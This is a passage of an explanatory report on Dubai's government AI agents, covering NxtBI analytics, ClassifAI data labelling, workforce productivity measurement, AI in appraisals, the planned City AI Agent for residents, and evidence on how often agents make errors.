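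The two forecasts are compatible, because Daley is talking about what the software can do and D'Souza about what employers will ask people to do. D'Souza's forecast is more reassuring for employees, but it is hard to reconcile with the savings targets, because the government doesn't save the hours that a former invoice clerk spends validating an agent's work. Dubai has not said whether it would rather keep many people employed as checkers or save most of the 812,000 hours.

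### Measured savings in government offices

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot offer some evidence from real offices. Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches documents inside programs such as Word and Outlook. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), by the UK's Government Digital Service, covers 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations who had access to Copilot from October to December 2024. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day.

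That is far more than the three to four minutes a day each of Dubai's employees would save if the 93 agents' target were divided among them. At 26 minutes a day, about 8,300 people would save 812,000 hours a year. The British figure is weak evidence that Dubai's target is modest, because it depends on users' own estimates and the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot. Few people know how long an email would have taken them without help, and those who enjoy a new tool may overestimate the time it saves.

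The UK's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial, which covered the same three months and 1,000 licences. About 70% of the users were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, combined diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Users reported saving time, especially on writing and summarising, and most were satisfied. But the evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, although measuring productivity was not a main aim of the study.

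The observed tasks suggest one reason. People with Copilot made presentation slides about seven minutes faster than people without it, but the slides were worse. If a colleague needs seven minutes to repair them, the department saves no time overall. Copilot users also analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department observed only a few people, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

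A third British trial, at the Department for Work and Pensions, did have a comparison group. The department surveyed Copilot users and colleagues without access, and in an evaluation published in 2026 it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison makes this figure more convincing than the 26 minutes, but it still relies on employees' own estimates of how long their work took.

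All three trials tested an assistant that waits for an employee to ask for help. An agent that matches invoices overnight could save more because no employee has to be present. It could also cost more, since an error may reach a supplier or a bank account before anyone sees it. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, so the poor Excel results are weak evidence of what a current model can do. The trials' most useful lesson for Dubai is that users' estimates of time saved did not establish that an office got more done.

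ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, is a closer match. It uses more than 115 agents in human resources, finance, procurement and auditing, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*. If ADNOC published how much staff time each invoice took before and after it introduced the agents, Dubai would have a local benchmark for the same kind of office work.

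Dubai is unusually well placed to run its own good test. Since the 85 entities share GRP, Digital Dubai could introduce each agent in stages, choose at random which entities get it first, and compare them with the entities still waiting. For invoices, the test should measure all the staff minutes spent on each one, including checks and corrections, and count wrong payments. It should record waiting time separately. An agent might cut the time to pay a supplier from ten days to one, but if an accountant worked on the invoice for only six minutes of those ten days, the office would save at most six minutes of staff time.

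Some of the necessary data may soon exist. The National's *Dubai government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (2026) describes a new system that will assess productivity in 32 government entities. Digital Dubai also publishes a yearly report on AI in the city, and the 2027 edition could compare the 93 agents' results with the targets. The most useful figures would be hours worked, overtime and filled posts in each of the three fields, for entities with and without the agents.

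## AI for official decisions and for measuring staff

NxtBI, the analysis platform that Sheikh Hamdan launched on the same day as the 93 agents, should let officials make comparisons on their own, such as overtime in entities with and without the agents. Until now, they would have asked an analyst for a report. The government is also measuring its workforce's productivity and studying whether AI should help assess individual employees.

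### From a question to a dashboard

Suppose the head of a finance office types, "How long did we take to pay suppliers in October?" According to Digital Dubai's description, which Al Bayan published in December, NxtBI then goes through these steps:

1. It picks the relevant data, in this case the dates when invoices arrived and payments went out.
2. It analyses the data, for example by counting the days for each invoice.
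3. It prepares forecasts, or simulations of a change such as hiring two more accountants.
4. It shows the results on an interactive dashboard, a screen of charts and figures.
5. The official decides what to do.

Users need no technical training, and Digital Dubai says they can build a dashboard in minutes instead of months. It also expects the platform to cut the cost of analysis and reporting by up to 75% within two years. It has not published the current cost, and a cut of 20% would also fit that projection. If each report costs a quarter as much but officials order four times as many, spending will stay the same. The months that a dashboard takes today probably also include waiting for another department to release its data, and NxtBI can shorten that wait only if it already has access.

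### How a valid query can answer the wrong question

Digital Dubai has not published NxtBI's design. Most systems of this kind give a language model the question and a list of the database's tables and columns. The model writes a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database runs the query, and other software turns the result into a chart. For the question about suppliers, the model might write:

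```
SELECT AVG(paid_date - received_date)
FROM invoices
WHERE received_date BETWEEN '2026-10-01' AND '2026-10-31';
```

This asks for the average number of days between receipt and payment for invoices that arrived in October. Suppose the official asks on 30 November and the database holds five invoices:

| Invoice | Received | Paid | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 October | 11 October | 10 |
| B | 5 October | 19 October | 14 |
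| C | 8 October | 20 October | 12 |
| D | 2 October | Not yet | 59 so far |
| E | 20 August | 9 October | 50 |

The query returns 12 days, the average of A, B and C. It leaves out E, which arrived in August, and D, because SQL excludes rows with a missing value from an average. If the official meant the invoices the office paid in October, the average should include E, which makes it 21.5 days. If she wanted to know how long suppliers who billed in October have waited, it should include D, which makes it almost 24 days and still rising.

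The database cannot detect a problem with the first query because the SQL is valid and the arithmetic is right. The official sees a dashboard figure of 12 days, which looks fine, while one supplier has waited nearly two months to be paid.

An analyst who knew the office would probably have asked which invoices she meant. NxtBI keeps a human at the end of the process but can remove the analyst in the middle, who knew things that were missing from the records. It could partly make up for this by showing how it interpreted the question next to the answer, such as "invoices received in October and already paid; one unpaid invoice excluded". The Department of Finance could also define common measures like payment time once, so that the model uses the approved definition. That would help less with new questions, which don't have a definition yet.

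These errors carry over into forecasts. If NxtBI predicted next year's payment times from the 12-day figure, its forecast would apply only to suppliers who get paid promptly. Officials can test a forecast by having the platform predict the last three months from earlier data and comparing the result with what happened. A simulation is harder to check because the office has no record of what two extra accountants would have done.

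### How accurate these systems are

The published descriptions of NxtBI give no accuracy figures, so public tests of other systems are the best available guide. In BIRD, a widely used test, software receives a question and a database and must write a query that returns the same result as a reference query. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentar-Scale-SQL*, reported a score of 81.67%, the highest at the time. People with database training scored about 93%.

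*Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) is a harder test built from the kind of databases that large companies use, some with more than 1,000 columns. An agent using OpenAI's o1-preview model solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 73% for a similar approach on BIRD. Newer models should score higher, but the gap between the two tests is still relevant to Dubai because a government's databases are closer to a large company's than to BIRD's.

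The tests are also unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) found errors in more than half of the questions it examined from BIRD and from a version of Spider 2.0. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so a system could lose marks for a correct query. A score of 82% is therefore a rough guide even to how well a system answers BIRD's own questions.

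Small error rates add up on a dashboard. If each figure has an 82% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a dashboard with six figures is entirely right only about 30% of the time. At 95% per figure the chance rises to 74%, and at 99% it is 94%. Digital Dubai could measure NxtBI's accuracy by collecting a few hundred questions that officials ask and comparing its answers with ones that analysts work out separately.

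Data.Dubai, the public portal for official statistics, has a feature called Talk to Data that answers questions in ordinary language, according to Al Bayan. Outsiders such as journalists could run a similar test on this feature by comparing its answers with the published tables. The result would not apply directly to NxtBI, which may use different software, but it would show how well Digital Dubai handles the same problem with simpler data.

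### Dubai Nexus and ClassifAI

The government has published nothing about Dubai Nexus beyond its name and its role in supporting the City AI Agent. Al Bayan reported that in December Digital Dubai exhibited a tool called DubaiNow Nexus, which helps entities add services to the DubaiNow app. The two may be related, but Al Bayan did not connect them.

Digital Dubai has explained the purpose of ClassifAI more clearly. It uses several AI agents to sort government data by sensitivity, which has to happen before other agents can safely read the data. Access-control software needs a label on each table or column to determine whether an agent may open it. Without labels, the government has to either block the agent from data it needs or let it read everything. A large government has too many columns for employees to label quickly by hand.

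Digital Dubai has not explained how ClassifAI's agents divide the work. One agent might propose a label based on a column's name and a sample of its contents, and another might check the label against the rules.

Suppose a set of databases has 10,000 columns, of which 500 contain sensitive information, and ClassifAI labels 98% of each kind correctly. It would wrongly restrict 190 harmless columns and leave ten sensitive ones open. Employees who need the restricted columns will complain and someone will correct the labels, but nobody has a reason to complain about the open ones, so agents could go on reading them for years. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the columns that ClassifAI marked as harmless, as well as those it had difficulty classifying.

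A table can expose personal information even when each column is labelled correctly. A job title and a salary band may each be harmless in a table of 5,000 employees, but if an entity has only one chief veterinarian, the two together reveal roughly what that person earns. NxtBI could reveal an exact salary by calculating the average for a department with one employee. The platform therefore needs to check its answers as well as the data it reads, for instance by withholding any average that covers fewer than ten people.

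### The workforce productivity system

In August 2026 the Dubai Government Human Resources Department adopted a single system for measuring workforce productivity across 32 government entities. Development began with a small pilot in 2020, and a committee set up under a 2023 resolution worked on the method, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai adopts unified Government Workforce Productivity Measurement System*. The department says its tools use machine learning and have drawn on millions of data points, but does not explain what the machine learning does.

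The legal basis is Executive Council Resolution No. 67 of 2025, which Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues resolution on Workforce Productivity Measurement System* summarises. The system compares the services an entity delivers with its number of staff, total salaries and actual working hours. Several bodies supply or see the information:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Each government entity | Supplies data on services, staff and budgets, and acts on recommendations |
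| Human resources department | Runs the system, reviews the results and recommends improvements |
| Department of Finance | Works with the human resources department to verify budgets |
| Digital Dubai | Advises on the platform, analysis tools and links between databases |
| General Secretariat of the Executive Council | Approves services and indicators, and receives reports |

These measures describe entities rather than individuals, and the resolution's summary mentions no scores for individual employees. But Ata reports in *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities* that the results will help authorities decide on staffing and spending. An office that appears overstaffed could therefore lose posts. Neither official announcement mentions publishing the results or showing them to employees.

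Abdullah Al Falasi, director general of the human resources department, said the system would improve the allocation of resources and the quality of services. This is a reasonable aim, because without a common measure, extra staff may go to the department that argues for them best. But the number of services delivered is a poor measure for a government that wants to abolish unnecessary procedures.

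A permit office with 20 employees might handle 10,000 renewals and 2,000 new applications a year, or 600 services per employee. The government then decides that permits no longer need renewing and moves ten employees elsewhere. The other ten handle the 2,000 applications, or 200 each. Measured productivity has fallen by two-thirds, although residents no longer have to renew permits and ten people are free for other work.

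Saleh Al Hammouri of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government supports the system, but warned in Al Bayan in November that an institution can process thousands of transactions efficiently while people still have to submit the same documents repeatedly. He also wrote that removing a useless procedure may be more productive than automating it, and that an institution can have good dashboards and still have a culture that rewards activity over results.

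Officials know about the problem. At an Executive Council seminar in October, they discussed a measure that would combine the volume of work with its results and how well it meets customers' needs, Emarat Al Youm reported. The permit office would do better under such a measure if it received credit for the renewals that residents no longer have to make. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would, because the department has not published the formula or the weight of each part.

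### AI in employees' annual appraisals

On 23 November, Al Falasi said that his department was also studying the use of AI in the annual appraisals of individual Dubai government employees. He told Emarat Al Youm that it had spent about two years redesigning the appraisal system, then restarted the study because AI was advancing so quickly.

Al Falasi argued that AI could measure employees' productivity and document their achievements more accurately, which might reduce disagreements with their managers. According to Al Bayan, he said employees could still appeal, within their entity and to central committees, whether an official or AI had made the decision. This wording leaves open the possibility of AI issuing ratings itself. He was firmer about recruitment, where trials already use AI to compare candidates, and said a human must remain part of the selection now and in the future.

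The department has not announced which data an AI appraisal would use, and may not have decided. GRP already holds attendance and performance records, and adding emails or computer activity would be much more intrusive. Officials have not said who would see the analysis or whether it would affect pay and promotion. Ratings can have consequences for at least the most senior staff. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves the Performance Management System for Dubai Government CEOs*, assessors must notify the human resources department after a chief executive receives two "below expectations" appraisals in a row, so that it can take action.

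Dubai's government may start using some AI in performance management before the study ends. At GITEX, two weeks after Al Falasi spoke, Digital Dubai exhibited AI agents for performance management, recruitment, payroll, procurement, contracts and finance. These cover the same fields as the 93 agents and are probably among them, though the WAM report in Al Bayan does not link the two. A performance management agent might only collect employees' objectives and remind managers of deadlines, which would be consistent with what Al Falasi said.

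The 93 agents also make it harder to measure staff performance fairly. If an agent handled 90 of an accountant's 100 invoices and left her the ten difficult ones, she would appear to do 90% less work in an appraisal that counted invoices, even though she was still doing the hardest part.

### Evidence on monitoring and appraisal

Al Falasi is right that managers' ratings are a problem. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, analysed ratings of more than 4,000 managers and found that over half of the variation came from the habits of individual raters. A record of an employee's work over the whole year could make her appraisal depend less on who her manager is and what he remembers.

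The evidence that monitoring makes people work better is much weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, and workers had better attitudes when it was more transparent and less invasive. Much of this research predates current AI, which can judge written reports in addition to counting calls or keystrokes. Newer systems might therefore do better, but they could also collect far more information about each person.

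Monitoring by an algorithm may itself do harm. *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with nearly 1,200 participants. People generally felt less autonomy under algorithmic monitoring than under human monitoring, and in two experiments they performed worse at generating ideas. In the fourth, participants imagined working in a call centre and were less inclined to resist the algorithm if it was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. The experiments were short and none tested government employees whose pay depended on the result, but they suggest that the purpose of the system matters as well as its accuracy.

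The research favours using AI to compile a record of an employee's work over using it to set her rating. The employee could see the same record as her manager, correct it and add work that the software missed, such as training a new colleague. The manager would then write the appraisal and be accountable for it. This would keep most of the benefit Al Falasi described, though some of the managers' own habits would still affect the ratings.

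The department could try this in some offices for a year before the results affect anyone's pay. Reducing disputes is one of its aims, but it should be careful about judging success by their number. Disputes may fall because the appraisals are fairer, or because employees think they cannot get a computer's appraisal overturned. Independent reviewers could tell the difference by checking a random sample of appraisals, including undisputed ones.

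## How the City AI Agent is meant to handle a resident's request

Unlike the 93 agents and NxtBI, which are for officials, the City AI Agent is for residents, who often don't know which department they need. It is meant to deal with all the departments for them "through a single, seamless experience", Saseendran reported. Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori of Digital Dubai said the government would also address needs proactively, starting some of the work before residents ask for it.

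Officials have said little more about how it would work, including whether the City AI Agent is one program or several. Saseendran's article refers to "AI agents" in the plural, which may mean that one assistant talks to residents while others work in the background. Any system with this aim would still have to go through roughly the same steps.

### From a request to a confirmed result

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can stop it |
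|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Sign-in through UAE PASS | Confirmed identity | No account, or a stranger with her phone |
| Interpret the request | Her message and answers to questions | A goal, dates and limits | Vague or contradictory wishes |
| Find the procedures and their order | The goal and the entities' current rules | List of tasks in order | Missing or outdated rules |
| Get permission to use data | List of records and planned actions | Permission for this job only | She refuses, or someone else must agree too |
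| Submit and pay | Forms, documents and a spending limit | Reference numbers and receipts | Rejected document, failed payment |
| Track replies | Reference numbers | Current status of each task | An entity is slow or asks for something new |
| Hand over to an official | Full history of the case | Decision or correction | No official is responsible for the whole case |
| Confirm the result | The entities' updated records | Proof that each task is complete | The records disagree |

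The City AI Agent could identify residents through UAE PASS, the national digital identity, which had more than 14 million users in December, according to Al Bayan. About 11 million people live in the UAE, so some accounts must belong to visitors or former residents, and the total does not show how many current residents could use the agent. A new arrival renting a first flat may not have an account, even though she may need the agent's help most.

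Signing in proves who a resident is, but it does not determine what the agent may do for her. If the agent could use her whole login, a request to renew a parking permit would also let it read or change anything else in her account. Giving the agent a separate digital permit for each job would be safer. The permit would list the records it can read, the forms it can submit, the most it can spend and the date its access ends, and each entity's system would check the permit before opening a record. Keeping Al Mansoori's promise that AI will act "within clear powers" requires some control of this kind.

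A language model is well suited to interpreting a resident's request, because residents write in many languages and describe their circumstances rather than name the official procedure. It is less reliable on the procedures themselves, since it may have learned a fee or a required document that has since changed. Each government entity could instead keep a catalogue entry for every service, listing the conditions, the documents, the fee and any steps the resident must complete first. The model would match the request to the right entries, and ordinary software would work out the order in which to complete the services. Someone would have to update an entry on the day a rule changed, which is tedious and easy to neglect.

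Many procedures take days, and a language model retains nothing about a case unless other software stores it. The system therefore needs a file for each case, with every task, reference number, deadline and reply. Ideally, an entity's software would send a notice to this file whenever something changed. Otherwise the agent has to keep checking, and a day may pass before it finds an official's request for another document.

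### Moving to a new flat

Moving home tests most of these steps because it involves several entities, a fixed date and other people. In Dubai, the Land Department provides tenancy services and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) provides the utilities. The order of tasks, the times and the amounts in this example are illustrative, not official.

On 10 February, a resident writes, "I'm moving from Deira to Al Barsha on 1 March." The agent asks for her new contract and the date she will leave the old flat. She uploads the contract and replies that she will return the old keys on 3 March. From this, the agent draws up a plan:

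| Task | What has to happen first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Register the new tenancy | The landlord confirms the contract | Apply by 26 February |
| Open the new electricity and water account | The registration is complete | Apply by 28 February |
| Change her address, including on her parking permit | The registration is complete | 1 March |
| Close the old electricity and water account | She returns the old keys | 3 March |

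The agent finds the deadlines by working backwards from the move. If DEWA needs one day to open the account, the Land Department needs two days to register the tenancy and the landlord takes up to five days to reply, the agent has to contact the landlord by 21 February, eight days before 1 March. Starting on 10 February leaves 11 days to spare.

The dates matter as much as the order. If the agent used 1 March for every step, DEWA would cut off electricity and water to the old flat while the resident still had two days to clean it. If it moved her parking permit as soon as the registration was complete, she might get a fine for parking outside her own building in Deira.

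Before submitting anything, the agent shows the resident the whole plan on one screen. It would send her contract to the Land Department, send her new address to DEWA and the body that issues parking permits, and pay a Dh200 registration fee and a Dh2,000 deposit. She approves the plan and sets a limit of Dh2,200. If the deposit turns out to be Dh3,000, the agent has to stop and ask her. One approval is probably safer than a separate question at each step, because people who are asked repeatedly soon start tapping "yes" without reading.

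The connection could drop after the agent sends the deposit but before a receipt arrives. If the agent sends the money again, she may pay Dh4,000 in total, but if it does nothing, she may have no electricity on 1 March. Programmers usually solve this by giving the payment a unique number and reusing it for every attempt. The payment system then recognises the repeat and returns the original receipt without charging her again.

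The agent needs a person's help when the Land Department rejects the registration because the previous tenant's contract is still on the register. The agent has no authority to cancel another person's contract, so it asks the landlord to do it. It also holds back the DEWA application, which would fail without a registered tenancy, and warns the resident about the delay. If the landlord has not replied by 24 February, the agent refers the case to a Land Department official and includes the new contract, the reason for the rejection and the date of the move.

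The official can correct the register but has no control over DEWA. When several entities are involved, each may reasonably believe that another is dealing with the delay. Dubai would need to make one official or team responsible for the whole move, with the power to press the others to act. The resident also needs a number to call on the evening of 28 February, regardless of who is legally liable for a mistake.

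If the landlord withdraws from the deal just before the move, the agent has to reverse what it has done. No single database covers every entity, so it cannot cancel the whole move at once. It closes the new DEWA account, requests the deposit back and then withdraws the registration. It also has to cancel the tasks it has not yet started. Otherwise it would close the resident's old account on 3 March and leave her without electricity in the only flat she has.

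If all goes well, the agent checks DEWA's records on 1 March instead of relying on the "application received" message. It also asks the resident whether the lights work, since an active account does not prove that the flat has power. After she returns the old keys, the case stays open until DEWA has sent the final bill and refunded her old deposit.

### How much of this needs an AI agent

Software that follows fixed rules could handle most of this request, as it could the employee's leave request. A resident moving home could submit the contract and two dates through a good online form, which would then start each task at the right time.

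Dubai already has a digital service that combines the procedures different government entities require after a UAE citizen dies in Dubai. Dubai Police won a government service award for it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed*, with partners including DEWA, Dubai Municipality, the Roads and Transport Authority and the federal health ministry. The award announcement does not mention AI. The entities' main achievement was agreeing on one shared procedure, which an AI agent could not have done for them.

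The service was part of a wider effort to simplify procedures under a policy called Services 360. Entities had redesigned 997 services by the time of the awards. The government reported 93% less waiting and fewer visits, 63% fewer requirements for applicants, and savings of Dh2.3 billion for customers and Dh1.6 billion for the entities. It did not explain how it calculated the savings. The Dh1.6 billion reportedly saved by simplifying procedures is more than ten times the Dh151 million target for automating office work with the 93 agents, although it may cover more than one year.

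An AI agent is more useful when a case doesn't fit the form. For example, a resident might be leaving a shared flat to a friend who will take over the electricity account, or her new landlord might live abroad and send a contract in Russian. A form that covered every such case would be too long, but an agent could ask only the two or three questions that apply to her. Dubai could therefore build fixed procedures for common events and let the agent choose between them, combine them and detect when none of them fits. This would also make the agent easier to test, because it would have fewer chances to invent a step.

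### The services Dubai already has

Several systems already do parts of this work. Digital Dubai exhibited most of them at GITEX, which ran from 8 to 11 December, but some of the exhibits may have been demonstrations rather than finished services.

| System | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE PASS | Confirms a user's identity | In use |
| DubaiNow | Brings services for individuals together in one app | In use |
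| DubaiAI | Answers questions about Dubai from official sources | In use |
| New version of DubaiAI | Completes services for the user | Shown at GITEX; public release unconfirmed |
| AI contact centre | Completes service requests during a phone call | Shown at GITEX; public use unconfirmed |
| 04 | Collects comments, suggestions and complaints for all entities | Shown at GITEX; extent of use unclear |
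| City AI Agent | Would coordinate procedures across entities | Approved but not released |

The new DubaiAI is the closest service to the City AI Agent and could become its first version, though officials have not said so. Digital Dubai has not listed the services DubaiAI can complete. Renewing a permit with one department would be useful, but it would not test the coordination needed in the moving example. By April 2026, Sheikh Hamdan had reviewed an earlier version of the idea, an AI agent that let people request and complete services in conversation. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities to integrate* says the agent could carry out the necessary actions "independently".

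In the AI contact centre, AI agents answer calls in several languages and try to complete the request during the call. If they can't, they transfer the caller to an employee and pass on the full context of the conversation, Al Bayan reported. This is the most specific description of a handover that Digital Dubai has given. Passing on the context would spare callers from repeating themselves. The employee also needs to know what the AI has already done, since a transcript may show that the caller asked to cancel an account but not whether the cancellation went through.

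Some of the other steps are harder by phone, because a caller cannot review a plan on a screen and a voice or phone number is weak proof of identity. The contact centre could send a written request to the caller's UAE PASS app, stating the action and the amount, and wait for her to approve it. People who phone because they find apps difficult would then need an employee's help, so the government should be careful about cutting phone staff.

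The 04 platform lets people send a complaint to any government entity from one place. AI reads it, translates it, sends it to the right entity and drafts a reply. This should help someone who doesn't know which office caused her problem. But if she is complaining about an AI agent, a second AI system may misread her complaint. A human should read complaints about automated decisions in the original language, or at least check a sample of the translations.

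DubaiNow is one of seven shared apps. The others cover business, tourism, transport, justice, construction and trade. According to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai launches Shared Digital Channels Initiative*, all Dubai government services will eventually go through these seven. Dividing services by subject is far better than having an app for every department, but a resident may still need more than one app. A resident who moves to a new flat and registers a small business there might need DubaiNow for the move and Invest in Dubai for the company. The City AI Agent would be most useful if it could handle both without making her choose an app first.

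### Bringing every service onto one platform

An agent can complete only the services that its software can access. In April 2026, Sheikh Hamdan told all Dubai government entities to integrate their services for individuals and businesses within one year, and put Digital Dubai in charge of coordination. The Dubai Media Office used the phrase "a unified digital platform" in the headline of its announcement but referred to several "specialised platforms" in the text, so he probably meant the seven apps rather than a single new one.

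Sheikh Hamdan had given a similar order years earlier. According to Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohamed directs Government entities to provide their consumer services*, he told entities to deliver all their digital consumer services through DubaiNow and gradually remove their own apps. Smart Dubai, Digital Dubai's predecessor, ran the project then. The new order suggests that departments were slow to give up their apps, or that moving the services was harder than expected.

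Some departments are still building their own tools for residents. At GITEX, Dubai Municipality showed DM Concierge, an AI self-service point where people can complete municipal services at any hour without visiting a service centre, Al Bayan reported. The municipality knows its own services best, so a specialised assistant may well give better answers. But if the City AI Agent cannot use the same services, residents would again have to know which department to approach. Abu Dhabi, which puts its services in one app called TAMM, faces the same choice between central and departmental tools.

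A service can also be integrated into DubaiNow only as a link to a department's website. A resident can use that link, but an agent needs a way to submit the application as data, receive a reference number and check the status later. Digital Dubai could report how many services meet that standard, which would be a better indicator of the City AI Agent's prospects than the number of services in the app.

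### The accelerator

In October 2026, the Dubai Future Foundation started a programme to help government entities design prototypes of AI agent services and put them to use. Its first phase will assess more than 300 possible uses across 33 entities, according to Al Bayan. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence runs the programme with Digital Dubai and the Dubai Electronic Security Center.

The entities will work with companies that hold the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate from the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence. This gives officials a ready list of suppliers, though a company's certificate does not prove that a particular agent works. Yousuf Hamad Al Shaibani, who heads the security centre, said that cybersecurity had to be part of every stage from planning to operation. He cited Dubai's Information Security Regulation and its AI security policy as rules that entities can follow.

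Officials said they would choose the most suitable uses for further development but did not publish their criteria. If each entity puts forward its nine best ideas, the programme may produce 33 sets of good departmental agents but very few that work across departments. A better approach for the City AI Agent would be to start with a few events, such as moving home or having a baby, and choose every service each event requires. The first services should also be easy to reverse, so changing an address would be a better one to learn from than cancelling a residence permit.

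The accelerator began only six weeks before Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent, so its prototypes are very unlikely to have shaped that decision. They could still shape the first release if the departments share their failures as well as their successes.

### Acting before the resident asks

Predictive public services have been an official aim since at least 2025. The government's first report on its use of AI, summarised in Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), includes them among its goals for 2035.

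A reminder that a permit expires next month is convenient for a resident because it can prevent a fine. People also miss out on help because they don't know it exists, and those who miss out often have the least time to search for it.

Proactive service can mean anything from a reminder to a completed transaction. The agent could remind a resident that her tenancy is ending, prepare the renewal for her to approve, or renew it unless she objects. She can ignore a reminder if she has other plans, but an automatic renewal could commit her to another year in a flat she wants to leave. Her silence is poor evidence of consent, since the message may have gone to an old phone number.

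To send an expiry reminder, software only has to read a date that one entity already has in its records. To predict that a resident is about to move, the system might combine data on their tenancy, electricity use, job and children's school, and the prediction would still often be wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 households will move next month. A system that detects 80% of movers will find 1,600. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000, it will flag 4,900 households that are staying. Only about a quarter of the 6,500 flagged households are moving. An unnecessary message offering help with a move is a small nuisance, but the agent needs the resident's confirmation before it starts closing an electricity account based on a prediction like this.

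The Dubai Media Office said in 2025 that the shared apps are meant to support proactive services through a single digital profile of each customer across all the platforms. The initiative also includes private companies' services. Officials promised high standards of cybersecurity and data governance but did not explain what the profile would contain, whether companies could see any of it, or how a resident could correct or refuse one.

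Even a system that protects data from thieves can use it in a way that harms the resident. A woman leaving a violent husband may need to set up a new tenancy and electricity account without anyone at her old address finding out. If the agent updated the whole family's records or sent a confirmation to a shared phone, it could reveal where she had gone. It should never pass a new address to relatives automatically, even if most families would find that convenient.

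Residents could choose separately which events the government may watch for and what the agent may do about each. Someone might accept reminders about permits, let the agent prepare renewals and refuse any prediction that uses her health records. Each message should include the reason it was sent, such as "Your tenancy contract ends on 28 February", and a way to stop similar messages. Giving the reason would put into practice the "explainability" that Dubai's 2025 AI policy requires of government entities. A resident who refuses should still be able to use the City AI Agent for requests she makes herself, since consent means little if refusing sends her back to visiting offices.

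## How such agents make mistakes and can be misled

If the 93 agents reach their target of 34 million tasks a year and get one in 1,000 wrong, they will make 34,000 errors a year, an average of 400 for each of the 85 entities. If they get one in 100 wrong, they will make 340,000. Many of these errors would do little harm, such as sending a reminder twice, and ordinary payment controls would stop some of the others. But even at the lower error rate, the average entity would have one or two errors to find every working day.

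### Errors over several steps

Small error rates add up over the steps of a request to the City AI Agent and over the figures on a dashboard. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

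To complete 99% of 20-step jobs correctly, an agent can fail at only about one step in 2,000.

Errors are "independent" if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often cluster. If the agent misreads a moving date of 1 March as 1 May, it will give the wrong date to the Land Department, the electricity company and the parking office. When errors cluster, more jobs are entirely correct than the table predicts, but each failed job contains several mistakes.

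The table's figures also apply only if nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each step catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the success rate for a single step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the success rate for 20 steps rises from 82% to 98%.

### Whether a model repeats its mistakes

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 tasks, each in four versions with different details, for a total of 544 questions. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and did not let the models use other software.

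The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If its errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have done much worse, scoring about 70%, which is its single-try score of 97.8% raised to the 16th power. It did better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Given four tries at a question, it found the right answer at least once in 97.9% of cases, barely more often than with one try.

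Running an agent twice on the same invoice is therefore a weak check. Checking the invoice with a second company's model also helps less than one might hope. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version while mostly solving the other three.

A model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail the other versions. An agent that handles a test invoice correctly may therefore still fail on one with a slightly different layout, so a department should test it on many real examples.

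About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, which matters when a resident photographs a contract or a supplier sends a scanned invoice. In 40% of the classified failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An accountant could easily miss an error that small, such as a delivery count of 96 instead of 95. Both percentages are approximate because another AI model classified the errors.

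The test only partly resembles government work, because it consists of short puzzles with no records to change or rules to look up. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Agents that read typed records in GRP would avoid most of the picture problems.

### Tests of paid work and customer service

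The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects instead of single answers. It contains 240 real freelance jobs in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). By July 2026 the figure was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November the AI company Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

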